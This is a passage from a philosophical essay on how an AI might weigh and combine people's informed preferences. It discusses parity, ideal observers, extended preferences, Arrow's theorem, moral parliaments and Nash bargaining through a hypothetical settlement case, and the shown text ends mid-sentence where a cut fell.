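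Someone who explains this by ignorance will say that we don't know premises 1, 2 and 4. Perhaps B is much better than A and Miriam can't see it. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), the philosopher Ruth Chang answers with the case of a person who tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and finds that neither tastes better to her. She also finds that a slightly more fragrant tea wouldn't taste better than the coffee. Ignorance is hard to believe here, because she is the authority on how the drinks taste to her.

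The answer does not apply well to A and B, since it is doubtful that anyone can try both lives as she might try both drinks. But the AI can be ignorant of which life is better only if there is a fact about which is better. If what is good for Miriam is by definition what her informed versions want for her, the AI already knows everything that could make one life better, and it knows that the versions disagree. Only someone who thinks that informed preferences are evidence of what is good for her, and do not constitute it, can still take the possibility of ignorance seriously.

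### Broome's objection and Chang's reply

John Broome argued in *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997) that there are no gaps in value of the kind that incomparability requires. His argument can be applied here to an imaginary row of religious communities, each slightly better than the one before. The first is clearly worse than B, and the last is clearly better. Some communities in between seem neither better nor worse than B.

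This middle zone appears to have blurred edges. It is hard to believe that one extra tap could take a community out of the zone and make it definitely better than B. So near the upper edge there should be a community, U, for which it is definitely false that B is better than U, but unclear whether U is better than B. Broome thinks this combination is impossible. If there is no case for calling B better and some case for calling U better, then U has an advantage, and he takes this to be enough to make U better. That contradicts the assumption that it is unclear whether U is better.

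So the zone can't both have blurred edges and contain communities that are definitely neither better nor worse than B. Since the edges do seem blurred, Broome concludes that the whole zone is vague, and that it isn't simply false anywhere in the zone that one life is better.

The argument depends on the step from "not false that U is better" to "U is better". A defender of incomparability can say that near the edge we are unsure where the incomparable communities stop. Uncertainty about that boundary needn't count in U's favour.

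Chang objects that vague cases and hard choices call for different responses. If a form asks whether a man with thinning hair is bald, a clerk can settle it by tossing a coin, and no real question remains. If an AI tossed a coin to settle whether A or B was better for Miriam, she would still want to know which was better. This contrast captures something about hard choices, but it may only show that more depends on them. The exact moment of a patient's death can be vague, for example, but nobody would want a doctor to settle it by tossing a coin.

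Chang also argues that A and B are comparable after all. The bleak community at the start of the row is worse than B and therefore comparable with it. Each later community improves slightly on the last in a single respect, and Chang doubts that so small a change could make two comparable things incomparable. If it never does, A is comparable with B, even if the small-improvement argument shows that A is neither better nor worse than B, nor equally good. A fourth relation must then hold between them, which she calls being on a par.

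The argument resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing them all does. Chang denies that her argument relies on the same trick. But if the zone has blurred edges, as Broome supposes, that would explain why no single step seems to make the difference, without the need for a fourth relation.

An AI should act differently depending on which of the four readings is correct. If it is merely ignorant, it should keep investigating, and if it has to act before it knows the answer, it should go by the probabilities and the stakes on each side. If the matter is vague, more investigation won't settle it. The AI, or preferably Miriam, can make the standard more precise in any reasonable way, but should then stick to it. An AI that weighs devotion heavily when it compares A with B shouldn't weigh it lightly when it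 compares A* with B.

If the lives are incomparable, neither is worse than the other, but the AI shouldn't treat them as tied. A small saving on building materials could settle a real tie, but it wouldn't make A better than B if the lives are incomparable, just as the water supply didn't. The AI would then need a rule for choosing that doesn't depend on finding the better option.

Parity gives the strongest reason to leave the choice to Miriam. Chang thinks that when options are on a par, a person can create a new reason to choose one of them by committing herself to it. An AI can't make that commitment for Miriam, but it can tell her that it has compared the lives as well as they can be compared and that the rest is up to her.

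To help tell ignorance from vagueness, incomparability and parity, an AI can check how the split among Miriam's versions changes as it informs them better. If the share who prefer A rises from half to nine tenths, the earlier disagreement probably came from something many of them didn't know. If the share stays near half while each version becomes surer of her own view, further simulation is unlikely to help. This check can't distinguish vagueness, incomparability and parity from one another, since all three would produce the same persistent split.

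## Whether one evaluator can stand in for everyone

Even if Miriam could settle her own preference between the religious community (A) and the city of the arts (B), an AI would still have to weigh it against Daniel's. The AI might leave that comparison to a single ideal mind that understands both points of view and ranks the outcomes for everyone. The philosopher Roderick Firth described such a mind as an impartial observer who can picture every fact. R. M. Hare described an archangel who acquires other people's preferences by understanding them. The economist John Harsanyi asked how an evaluator would choose between being one person in one outcome and being somebody else in another.

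### The ideal observer

Firth (1951), in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*, proposed that a moral statement is about how any ideal observer would react to an act or situation. He gave this observer six traits:

- **Omniscience about nonmoral facts:** the observer knows every fact that is not itself a moral one.
- **Omnipercipience:** it can imagine all those facts, and the consequences of every possible act, as vividly as if it were perceiving them all at once.
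- **Disinterestedness:** it has no special interest in any particular person or thing, including itself.
- **Dispassionateness:** it has no emotions, such as jealousy or personal hatred, towards particular people.
- **Consistency:** it reacts in the same way to cases that are alike.
- **Normality:** in all other respects it is an ordinary human being.

According to a summary from the Swiss university EPFL, Firth did not give his observer moral knowledge because an observer who already knew what was right would make the definition circular.

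Omnipercipience causes the most trouble for A and B. The observer can picture Miriam at prayer and Daniel at his easel at the same time. But if the observer had to share Miriam's certainty that God is near in order to imagine it, its convictions would conflict, just as those of a judge who had lived in both places would. It would also stop being dispassionate if it took on Miriam's love for her teachers and Daniel's for his friends. Omnipercipience is therefore coherent only if the observer can understand convictions and attachments without sharing them.

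An observer of this kind could predict exactly how disappointed Miriam would be in B. But to rank A against B it would also need a reaction of its own, and Firth's conditions don't determine what that reaction would be. Disinterestedness prevents the observer from favouring Miriam because she is Miriam, but it allows a general preference for devout lives over artistic ones, since that isn't directed at any particular person. Two observers could therefore meet all six conditions and still disagree about A and B, if one preferred devout lives, the other preferred artistic ones, and both preferences fell within the normal human range. Firth's definition requires all ideal observers to react in the same way, so neither "A is better" nor "B is better" would then be true. A designer could narrow the definition of "normal" until the observers agreed, but this would mean taking a side between Miriam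 and Daniel.

### Hare's archangel

The archangel in Hare's *Moral Thinking* (1981) has superhuman knowledge and powers of thought, and no human weaknesses. Hare argued that it would choose whatever best satisfied everyone's preferences, weighted by their strength. Rabinowicz (2009) reconstructs the argument in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*. For Hare, a moral judgement about one situation also applies to the imaginary situations in which the people involved have traded places. Someone deciding whether to do something to Daniel must therefore imagine undergoing it as Daniel, with his body, character and desires.

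Hare then made his most controversial claim, that if I fully know what I would prefer in Daniel's place, I must now have an equally strong preference about what should happen to me if I were in his place. Allan Gibbard called this principle Conditional Reflection. When the archangel fully represents Daniel and Miriam, it therefore acquires an aversion to living in A if it were Daniel and a desire to live in A if it were Miriam.

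Hare thought this turned a conflict between people into a conflict within one mind, which the archangel could resolve by following the stronger preference. He gave the example of a motorist who wants to move a bicycle so he can park. If the bicycle were his own, he would move it whenever parking mattered more to him than the inconvenience of moving it. Once he has acquired the cyclist's mild aversion to having it moved, he can decide the same way.

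The archangel doesn't have to believe and doubt at once, because its preference for A concerns being Miriam and its preference for B concerns being Daniel. However, preferences about different cases may not conflict, which Rabinowicz calls the No-Conflict Problem. He imagines having a preference of strength 4 for cycling to a meeting, where two waiting students want him to drive, with preferences of strength 3 and 2. Under Conditional Reflection, he has an aversion of strength 3 to cycling in the imaginary case where he is the first student, and one of strength 2 in the case where he is the second. Cycling in the real case frustrates neither aversion.

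Hare can reply that a moral judgement must prescribe the same action in all three cases. The cyclist could extend his own preference to the imaginary cases and check whether it outweighs the preference he would have in each. With only one student, the stronger preference wins, as Hare wanted. With two students, his 4 outweighs the 3 in one case and the 2 in the other, so he cycles, even though the students' preferences add up to 5. The philosopher Ingmar Persson suggested that the cyclist should treat himself as equally likely to be any of the three people. The expected value of cycling is then (4 − 3 − 2)/3 = −⅓, so he drives. But this requires him to ignore his knowledge of who he is, although Hare's argument relied on thinkers using all the information they have.

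Rabinowicz also notes that Hare largely assumed that one scale can measure the strength of different people's preferences. An archangel with copies of Miriam's and Daniel's preferences might feel which was stronger. To trust that feeling, it would need to know that copying had preserved the strength of both preferences, and checking this would require the comparison it was trying to make.

### Understanding a fanatic

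Suppose a third settler is a zealot who wants theatre-goers driven out of the settlement. The archangel could know exactly how strongly he wants this, but that knowledge may not make it want theatre-goers driven out in the case where it is the zealot. Rabinowicz raises this objection with the example of a sadist. He knows that he would want to cause pain if he were sadistic, but this doesn't make him now want to cause pain in that hypothetical case. He can understand the preference and still regard it as corrupt.

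Hare replied that calling some person "I" is partly a way of taking that person's side. If someone is being maltreated and I really think of the victim as myself, I will share the victim's aversion. Hare thought the archangel should count fanatics' preferences too, but that their victims' preferences would normally outweigh them. He accepted that a fanatic whose preferences were strong enough would have to get his way, but he did not expect to meet one in real life.

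The reply about "I" is persuasive for pain, since someone who feels indifferent to being burned has probably not imagined it properly. It is much less persuasive for ideals, because Miriam can imagine becoming a zealot and hope that somebody would stop her, while knowing that the zealot would be her. Rabinowicz suggests that Conditional Reflection might be better understood as a condition on people who are ideally self-integrated and self-confident. Miriam may not have that confidence in everyone she might become. For example, the version of her from A may think that becoming the version from B would be a loss.

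According to *John Hare's God's Command, 4.3.3, "Ideals"*, a summary on the website Moral Apologetics, Hare admitted that his theory could not accommodate ideals. Gibbard argued that Hare's proof of utilitarianism fails if it has to cover them. This is a serious limitation for the settlement, because Miriam's preference for A and Daniel's for B are mostly about ideals. If the AI left ideals out, it could still plan for their comfort, but it would ignore most of their disagreement.

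### The separateness of persons

Rawls objected to resolving conflicts between people as if they were conflicts within one person. In *A Theory of Justice*, he wrote that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". A patient who puts up with the dentist's drill now will enjoy better teeth later, but a person who is made worse off for someone else's benefit doesn't get that benefit herself.

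Tenenbaum's *Good and Good For* illustrates this with Bill, who loses part of his income in a fair redistribution to people who are worse off. Bill may agree that this ought to happen, but it is still a sacrifice for him, and someone else's gain doesn't make up for it. Miriam would be in a similar position if the archangel chose B. She would lose the life she wanted, and Daniel's happiness would not compensate her as her own later happiness might have.

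Tenenbaum adds that someone can reasonably be glad that she, and not a stranger, inherits some money, but it would make no sense for an impartial observer to care which of them gets it. Like that observer, a mind that merged everyone would have no reason to care whether Miriam or Daniel got the life they wanted, though it could record that one of them did.

Hare replied that giving equal weight to everyone's equal interests is a way of taking each person seriously. The archangel considers every position and gives nobody's preferences extra weight, and it can do this while recognizing that Miriam and Daniel are different people. This answers the charge that it overlooks people, but it doesn't show that a gain for Daniel can justify a loss for Miriam in the way that a later gain for Miriam could.

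A designer could respond by building an evaluator that gives priority to whoever would be worse off, or that never imposes very large losses on anyone. Rawls's objection therefore counts against one way of combining people's interests, but doesn't rule out using a single evaluator. The new evaluator would still have to know whether Miriam in B would be worse off than Daniel in A.

### Preferences about being someone else

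We can compare well-being between people in two ways. We make a level comparison when we say, for example, that A is better for Miriam than B is for Daniel. We make a unit comparison when we say that Miriam would lose more than Daniel would gain if the AI built B instead of A. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, think that some comparisons of both kinds are obviously true. For example, someone who gives $5 towards a mosquito net loses much less than a child can expect to gain from being protected against malaria.

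Ordinary preferences don't supply such comparisons. Miriam's ranking is about her own life and Daniel's is about his, so neither compares her life with his. Harsanyi's solution was to use extended preferences, which are preferences between being one person in one outcome and being another person in another outcome, with each person's tastes and character included. Someone who prefers (Miriam, A) to (Daniel, B) would rather live in A as Miriam, with her faith and tastes, than in B as Daniel, with his.

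Greaves and Lederman argue that people can have such a preference even if nobody could be someone else. They say that people already have attitudes about their own place in the world that differ from their attitudes about named individuals. They use an example from the philosopher John Perry, who knew that someone in a supermarket was spilling sugar but didn't know it was him. When he realised this, he learned something about his own place in the situation. Preferences can also be about one's own place, and people can prefer things they know to be out of reach, as when an incurably ill person would prefer to be well.

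An evaluator's ranking of the pairs provides level comparisons, and her preferences between gambles provide unit comparisons. Suppose that Leo, a musician, and Ruth, a scholar of religious texts, both rank (Miriam, A) highest and (Daniel, A) lowest. We can give these pairs 100 and 0. Leo thinks that being Daniel in B for certain is exactly as good as a 90% chance of being Miriam in A and a 10% chance of being Daniel in A, so he gives (Daniel, B) a value of 90. The same method yields the other numbers:

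| | Leo | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| (Miriam, A) | 100 | 100 |
| (Daniel, B) | 90 | 60 |
| (Miriam, B) | 30 | 20 |
| (Daniel, A) | 0 | 0 |

By Leo's numbers, Miriam loses 70 and Daniel gains 90 if the AI builds B instead of A. By Ruth's, Miriam loses 80 and Daniel gains 60. If it adds up gains and losses, the AI should build B using Leo's numbers and A using Ruth's, even though Leo and Ruth rank the four pairs in the same order. Philosophers and economists also dispute whether numbers derived from gambles measure well-being at all.

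If extended preferences could provide reliable comparisons, they would also help within a single life. Greaves and Lederman point out that we can treat periods of a life with different preferences as if they belonged to different people. The AI could then compare being the version of Miriam who lives in A with being the version who lives in B, as Bykvist's method for changing preferences requires.

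### Why evaluators differ

Harsanyi thought that fully informed evaluators would all have the same extended preferences. He argued that people's preferences have causes, such as their genes and upbringing, and that the same psychological laws apply to everyone. If two people seem to disagree about the value of a life, we can add the causes of their preferences to the description of what they are comparing. Kenneth Arrow similarly suggested counting a person's ability to enjoy wine among the goods she has, along with the wine. He thought everyone should value a complete list of such goods in the same way.

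Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, argues that this confuses what a preference is about with what produced it. He uses a formula for how a person's age affects her taste for comfort and excitement. A similar formula for Miriam might be

*U* = *sr* + (1 − *s*)*a*,

where *r* is the amount of religious observance in her life, *a* is the amount of art, and *s* is the share of her upbringing that was religious. With *r* = 8 and *a* = 2, *U* rises from 5 to 6.8 as *s* rises from 0.5 to 0.8. This might seem to show that a more religious upbringing would be better for her. But we can also divide the formula by *s*:

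*V* = *r* + (1 − *s*)*a*/*s*.

For any given upbringing, *V* represents the same preferences between observance and art, but it falls from 10 to 8.5 over the same range. The formulas describe how upbringing shapes Miriam's preferences and contain no information about which upbringing is better. Even if scientists found one formula for how everyone's preferences arise, they wouldn't have found a preference that everyone shares.

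Broome offers himself as a counterexample to Harsanyi. He would rather be an academic with an academic's characteristics than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's, because he values contributing to knowledge. He knows he would value it less as a financial adviser, but he values it now. He expects a financial adviser to have the opposite preference. Similarly, Miriam may know everything that led Daniel to love art and still prefer being herself in A to being Daniel in B, while Daniel prefers the reverse.

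Broome (1998), in *Extended preferences*, concludes that comparisons of well-being need a basis other than such preferences. Since he thinks these comparisons are clearly possible, he rejects the view that everything we know about people's well-being must come from their preferences.

### Disagreeing about another person's life

Greaves and Lederman find a further problem when evaluators disagree about what is better for one and the same person. We can adapt their argument to the settlement. Suppose that A would give Daniel a respected post and Miriam an ordinary one, while B would give Miriam a comfortable house and Daniel a cramped one. Miriam and Daniel both value these advantages, but each thinks they matter less than the way of life. From best to worst, their extended preferences are:

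- **Miriam:** (Daniel, A), (Miriam, A), (Miriam, B), (Daniel, B).
- **Daniel:** (Miriam, B), (Daniel, B), (Daniel, A), (Miriam, A).

An AI might try to combine these using two reasonable rules. One is that each person's own preference determines which outcome is better for her. This places (Miriam, A) above (Miriam, B), and (Daniel, B) above (Daniel, A). The other rule applies the Pareto rule to pairs, so that if every evaluator prefers one pair to another, it ranks higher. This places (Miriam, B) above (Daniel, B), and (Daniel, A) above (Miriam, A). Together, the rules produce a circle:

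(Miriam, A) > (Miriam, B) > (Daniel, B) > (Daniel, A) > (Miriam, A).

The circle could not arise if Miriam accepted Daniel's preference for B for the case where she is Daniel. Harsanyi's principle of acceptance requires this of every rational evaluator. Hare's Conditional Reflection would have much the same effect, because Miriam would acquire Daniel's preference about being Daniel by fully representing him.

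Harsanyi defended the principle as a form of consumers' sovereignty, under which people's interests depend on their own preferences rather than on what others think is good for them. Greaves and Lederman reply that one can respect someone's right to choose without sharing her preference. Quinn may think Petra should choose her own dinner, but he could still prefer fish to meat if he were Petra, with Petra's taste for meat. Prasanta Pattanaik, another economist, argued that to imagine someone's experience, an evaluator must imagine himself transformed into that person. But two people can imagine the same thing equally well and react to it differently.

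Greaves and Lederman conclude that anyone who wants to base both well-being and comparisons between people on preferences has only three options, each with a serious drawback.

One option is to require only ordinary rationality and knowledge of the facts. Miriam may then keep her view that Daniel would be better off in A. Because of the circle, an AI that also respects unanimous preferences between pairs will sometimes have to overrule a person's informed preference about her own life.

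Another is to require that informed people always prefer what is in fact at least as good. This makes the principle of acceptance true if each person's own preferences determine what is better for her. However, if informed people still disagree about whether it is better to be Miriam in A or Daniel in B, neither life can be better and the two can't be equally good. The same would apply to almost any two people's lives. If even one informed person regarded education as harmful, a life with more education could not be better than an otherwise similar life with less.

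The remaining option is to require that informed preferences exactly match the facts about what is better, so every informed person has the same extended preferences. But those facts are supposed to come from informed preferences, so the explanation is circular. Greaves and Lederman compare it to a theory that 1 + 1 = 2 because rational people believe it, where being rational includes having true beliefs about arithmetic. One person's informed preferences could also change simply because another person existed, since the two people's informed preferences would have to agree.

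An AI that only estimates well-being can tolerate some errors about Daniel, but the circularity would still be a practical problem for it. It could not work out either Miriam's or Daniel's informed preferences before the other's. It would have to look for the shared ranking closest to everyone's actual psychology, which means deciding how much each person's mind should change.

### What aggregating the evaluators would require

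If evaluators disagree, an AI might combine their extended preferences into one ranking. *Aggregating extended preferences* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) examines what this would take, and *Aggregating Moral Preferences* (Adler, 2016) independently investigates the same problem. The simplest rule ranks one pair at least as high as another only if every evaluator does, which gives each evaluator a veto. In a country of millions, somebody would probably object to almost every comparison, so the rule would leave almost all of them undecided.

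Greaves and Lederman prove that it is hard to avoid these vetoes. Their result is a relative of Arrow's impossibility theorem in voting theory, but it allows the combined ranking to have gaps. Apart from the trivial condition that every pair is at least as good as itself, it assumes that:

- If every evaluator prefers one pair to another, the first ranks higher.
- If one pair is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third.
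- The comparison between two pairs depends only on how the evaluators compare those two.
- The method gives no one special treatment, except that it may give each person extra influence over pairs in which she is the person concerned.
- The method can handle a sufficiently wide variety of preferences.

Any method that meets these conditions gives every evaluator a veto over every comparison in the range where preferences can vary this much. Using numbers like Leo's and Ruth's doesn't help, because the unit of each evaluator's scale is arbitrary, as it was for the utilities of Miriam's two versions.

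Greaves and Lederman recommend giving up the condition that only the two pairs in question matter. They suggest starting from the Kemeny–Young rule, under which the AI counts how many comparisons in each possible ranking conflict with each evaluator's and chooses the ranking with the fewest conflicts in total. They do not endorse the rule as it stands because it ignores how strong preferences are.

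Suppose the evaluators are Daniel and two people with Miriam's extended preferences from the example of the post and the house. There are six comparisons between the four pairs, and Miriam's ranking conflicts with Daniel's on four of them. Across the three evaluators, her ranking has 4 conflicts in total, Daniel's has 8, and every other ranking has more than 4. The AI would therefore adopt Miriam's ranking, which places (Daniel, A) above (Daniel, B), so two people would have outvoted Daniel about which life was better for him. Giving Daniel extra influence over pairs that involve him could prevent this, but someone would have to decide how much extra influence he gets.

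Greaves and Lederman also suggest looking for comparisons outside extended preferences. One method sets each person's best outcome at 1 and worst at 0. A and B then tie for Miriam and Daniel, because each is one person's best and the other's worst, even though Miriam or Daniel may have much more at stake. The result can also change when the AI considers another outcome, such as a settlement that bans religion. Suppose Miriam likes this settlement least of all, so B rises from 0 to 0.7 for her. Daniel finds the settlement tolerable, so his numbers for A and B stay the same. B now beats A, because building B instead of A lowers Miriam's number by only 0.3 and still raises Daniel's by 1, although neither has changed their mind about A or B. The AI could include every possible outcome from the start, but it isn't clear which outcomes count as possible.

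Another suggestion is that one person's desire can simply be stronger than another's. Parents assume this when they say that one child wants an extra scoop of ice cream more than another does. Greaves and Lederman think the idea deserves more work. To use it, an AI would need a way to measure the strength of the children's desires without assuming how they compare.

### An AI that models everyone

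A single evaluator can fail because no mind could occupy all the viewpoints it has to judge, or because it understands every viewpoint but ranks outcomes by its own standards. An AI can avoid the first problem by keeping separate models of Miriam and Daniel, as it could for the two versions of Miriam, and predicting what each would prefer without sharing their convictions. This may not amount to appreciating their lives, but the AI does not have to change its own convictions each time it considers a different person.

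However, storing these models isn't enough for the AI to rank A and B. Two copies of it could have identical, perfect models of everyone in the settlement, but one could weigh lives by Leo's numbers and the other by Ruth's. They would make the same predictions about Miriam and Daniel in every situation, but the copy using Leo's numbers would build B and the other would build A. Studying Miriam and Daniel further would not resolve the disagreement, because the copies already agree about both of them.

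The AI might try to avoid relying on any evaluator's numbers by measuring something in people's brains. Greaves and Lederman note that hedonists, who hold that well-being consists in pleasurable experience, can base comparisons on similarities between brain states. But this is also a standard, one that Miriam doesn't accept. A week of fasting might score badly even if she considered it one of the best weeks of her life. If the AI instead learned to compare lives from what people have written about them, its standard would depend on whose writing it had read.

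Some comparisons hardly depend on the standard. Leo, Ruth and nearly everyone else would rather be Daniel in the mixed town (C) than Miriam in prison. An AI could compare lives by many different standards and rely only on the results they share. It could then be confident that imprisoning Miriam to give Daniel slightly better water would be wrong, but it would have no answer about A and B, because Leo's standard and Ruth's give opposite results.

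## Combining extrapolated people by voting and bargaining

An AI would not need a standard like Leo's or Ruth's if it could reach a decision by applying a fixed rule to the settlers' own preferences. Members of a parliament pass laws without understanding every constituent's life, and a buyer and a seller can agree on a price while knowing little about each other. The AI could similarly let its models of the settlers vote or bargain.

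### Arrow's theorem

A majority vote between Miriam and Daniel would always end in a tie when they disagree. Suppose instead that three other settlers vote on the religious community (A), the city of the arts (B) and the mixed town (C). From best to worst, they rank them as follows:

- **Noor:** A, B, C.
- **Tomas:** B, C, A.
- **Eva:** C, A, B.

Noor and Eva prefer A to B, Noor and Tomas prefer B to C, and Tomas and Eva prefer C to A. Each option loses to another by two votes to one, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the town. If the AI first holds a vote between A and B and then puts the winner against C, C wins. If it starts with B and C, A wins, and if it starts with C and A, B wins.

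The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no cleverer way of counting rankings avoids this kind of trouble altogether. He considered rules that take everyone's ranking of three or more options and produce one ranking for the group, and he set five conditions:

- The rule works for any rankings that people might have.
- The group's ranking is complete and contains no circles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranks it higher.
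- How the group ranks two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- Nobody is a dictator, meaning someone whose preferences the group's ranking always follows, whatever the others want.

No rule for a finite group of two or more people meets all five conditions. The proof uses the same circle. A set of people is decisive if the group ranks one option above another whenever everyone in the set does. By the third condition, the whole group is decisive. Any decisive set with at least two members can be split into two parts. Suppose the first part ranks the options as Noor does, the second part as Tomas does, and everyone outside the set as Eva does.

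Both parts prefer B to C, so the group ranks B above C. If the group ranks A at least as high as B, it must also rank A above C, even though only the first part prefers A to C. Otherwise, it ranks B above A, even though only the second part prefers B to A. Either way, one part has prevailed over everybody else on some pair. Arrow showed that, under his conditions, people who can do this for one pair are decisive for every pair. That part is therefore a smaller decisive set, and repeating the argument shrinks the set to one person, who is a dictator.

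Designers have to give something up. They could give up the fourth condition by using the Kemeny–Young rule, which Greaves and Lederman considered for combining evaluators. They could also let the AI leave some pairs unranked.

Rankings also leave out how much people care. Suppose the AI has asked Miriam and Daniel about gambles and worked out these utilities:

| | Miriam | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
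| A (religious community) | 10 | 0 |
| B (city of the arts) | 2 | 10 |
| C (mixed town) | 5 | 6 |

If the AI adds the numbers, B wins with 12, ahead of C with 11 and A with 10. But the units are as arbitrary as they were for Miriam's two versions, and if we double her numbers, A wins with 20. An AI with a common scale for the two of them could add their numbers. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that utilities without a common scale do not escape Arrow's result. Strength of preference therefore helps only if the AI can compare it between people or is willing to break one of Arrow's conditions.

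### A parliament of delegates

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested an imaginary parliament for a different problem, in which one person is unsure which moral theory is true. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true, and the delegates negotiate and vote. Bostrom (2009) described this as a kind of metaphor that was a bit under-determined but seemed to get things roughly right.

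Newberry and Ord (2021) worked out a more definite version in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. In their example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. She gives 40% probability to a theory that counts only human welfare and favors the pie, which she would enjoy most. She gives 30% to a theory that counts pigs but not clams and favors the linguine, and 10% to one that counts all animals and favors the curry. The remaining 20% goes to a rule against eating pork, which permits either of the other dishes. Kira would eat the pie if she followed her most probable theory, or the linguine if she picked the dish most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably choose the curry, because no delegate objects strongly to it.

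The delegates reach this compromise because of the voting rule, which Newberry and Ord call proportional chances voting. An option with 40% of the votes has a 40% chance of winning, so even a small party can make a bad result more likely. This gives a large party a reason to offer the small party something. Delegates can also trade votes on one motion for votes on another.

Suppose the settlers have to decide whether to close shops on the holy day and whether to build a theatre. Closing the shops is worth 8 to Miriam and −2 to Daniel, while the theatre is worth 8 to Daniel and −2 to Miriam. If they oppose each other on both motions, each motion has an even chance of passing, and each person can expect ½ × 8 − ½ × 2 = 3. If they trade votes and both motions pass, each gets 8 − 2 = 6. To agree to the trade, each only has to compare their own stakes in the two motions, so nobody has to know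 whether an 8 for Miriam matters as much as an 8 for Daniel.

The Arbital article on CEV adopts the parliament partly for this reason. Vegans could protect animals without controlling the AI, because they could use much of their influence on that one issue, and few other people would care enough about harming animals to use more influence against them.

A real lottery would sometimes pick an option that almost everyone hates. Newberry and Ord therefore let the delegates negotiate and vote as if a lottery would decide, and then choose the option with the most votes. This protects a minority only when there is a compromise that the majority prefers to the lottery. With the eighty settlers like Daniel and twenty like Miriam, the imaginary lottery gives B an 80% chance if each group votes for its favourite. That chance is worth 8 to Daniel and C is worth only 6, so his side refuses C. B then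 wins by eighty votes to twenty, and Miriam gets 2 instead of the 3.6 she would expect from a real lottery.

Newberry and Ord stipulate that the delegates don't know the lottery is fictitious. This is harmless when the delegates stand for moral theories, but stranger when they stand for people whom the AI has extrapolated to know more. Such people would be well placed to work out the truth, and the majority would then stop making concessions. To prevent this, the AI would have to hide how the vote works from them, even though it is consulting them because they are well informed.

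The parliament's choices can also form a cycle, as those of Noor, Tomas and Eva do, if it holds a separate vote on each pair of options. Newberry and Ord call this a major theoretical defect. They note that a parliament making narrow decisions one at a time can end up with a series of choices that every delegate thinks worse than some other series. Bundling all the decisions into one vote would fix this, but the vote would be too complicated for a person to carry out. An AI could perhaps manage a much larger bundle than a person could.

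### A parliament within one person

Muehlhauser and crazy88 propose a parliament of one person's informed versions. The AI simulates Miriam from several starting times and along several paths of development, then appoints some of the resulting versions as members. Muehlhauser and crazy88 say they would consider themselves better informed about their own values if they learned what such a parliament had decided.

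They argue that this answers the objection about too many voices and the ones about amnesia. They are less sure that it answers the "better off dead" objection, since a parliament of very fortunate versions of a person might share the same bias against ordinary lives. If most of a person's possible lives would drive her insane, choosing members at random could also produce what they call "a vote by the mad".

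Muehlhauser and crazy88 admit that no member has the experience to compare her own life with all the others, and bargaining can make the resulting mistakes matter more. Suppose one member would get 10 from A and 2 from B, so an even lottery between them is worth 6 to her. She thinks C would be worth 5, so she rejects it, but if she had lived in a mixed town, she would have valued it at 7 and accepted it. The other members see only her refusal, so they can't tell whether she has imagined C wrongly or simply doesn't like it.

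The members' weights are also harder to justify than in Bostrom's original proposal. There, a moral theory's share of the seats depends on how probable the person thinks it is. With several people, one seat each is at least a natural place to start. But the two versions of Miriam aren't rival hypotheses. If the AI simulates seventy religious upbringings and thirty artistic ones, the majority for A may reflect only which upbringings the AI chose to simulate.

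Muehlhauser and crazy88 say that whether these gaps are fatal depends on whether the members collectively know enough to produce a good place to live. A parliament can give the AI an answer, and perhaps a reasonable one, even though no member has the knowledge the full-information account required. In a comment on their post, Yudkowsky valued the parliament more as an effective-sounding procedure for turning several volitions into one than as a plausible final theory of ethics.

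### Bargaining over the settlement

Negotiating delegates need some idea of what counts as a fair deal. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that bargainers should choose the outcome with the largest product of gains, measuring each person's gain from the disagreement point, the outcome they will get if they fail to agree. For Miriam and Daniel, the rule is to maximise

(*u*ₘ − *d*ₘ) × (*u*ₙ − *d*ₙ),

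where *u*ₘ and *u*ₙ are their utilities and *d*ₘ and *d*ₙ are what the disagreement point is worth to them.

Suppose the AI will build nothing if they don't agree, and this is worth 0 to each of them. The products are then 10 × 0 = 0 for A, 2 × 10 = 20 for B, and 5 × 6 = 30 for C, so the AI should build the mixed town. If we double Miriam's numbers, all three products double and C's is still the largest. The rule needs no common scale, because changing someone's unit never changes the order of the products.

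Nash proved that his rule is the only one with four properties. It never picks an outcome if another would be better for one person and no worse for the other. Changing the unit or zero point of either person's utility scale does not change the choice. If the bargainers' positions are symmetrical, they gain equally. Removing options that the rule would not have chosen does not change the choice, provided the disagreement point stays the same. His proof assumes that the bargainers can also agree on lotteries between outcomes.

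Allowing lotteries changes the result in the settlement. If the AI builds B with probability *p* and A otherwise, Miriam can expect 10 − 8*p* and Daniel can expect 10*p*. The product is

(10 − 8*p*) × 10*p* = 100*p* − 80*p*²,

which is largest at *p* = 0.625. Miriam can then expect 5 and Daniel 6.25, for a product of 31.25, slightly more than the 30 from C. At this point, any small change raises one person's gain by no larger a percentage than it lowers the other's.

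In expectation, the lottery is as good as C for Miriam and slightly better for Daniel. But once the AI draws the result, one of them will get their favourite way of life, and the other will spend decades somewhere worth 2 or 0 to them. Someone who thinks fairness concerns the lives people end up with has a reason to keep C and forbid the lottery. Nash's rule can't settle whether to allow the lottery, because it takes the set of permissible agreements as given.

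Adding utilities would never select C here, however the AI weighted Miriam and Daniel, because C would beat A only if Miriam had less than about 55% of the weight and beat B only if she had more than about 57%. Newberry and Ord make a similar point in favour of their parliament. When A is barely conscionable on one view and B is on another, they think a middling option can be more appropriate than either, though adding scores will usually select an extreme.

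### Where the bargaining starts

Nash's rule avoids comparing Miriam with Daniel, but its result depends on the disagreement point, which is what happens if they fail to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) studied this problem for moral theories in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*. They point out that nothing in the world determines what would happen if two theories failed to agree, because theories bargain only metaphorically. The same is largely true of extrapolated people. They exist only as the AI's models, so the designer decides what happens if their negotiation fails.

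Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several natural candidates. One is to give each party the worst it could get from any available option. Another is the random dictator point, at which each party gets its favourite option with a probability equal to its weight. The starting point could also come from outside the negotiation, for example from what would happen if the agent did nothing. In the settlement, these candidates lead to different towns:

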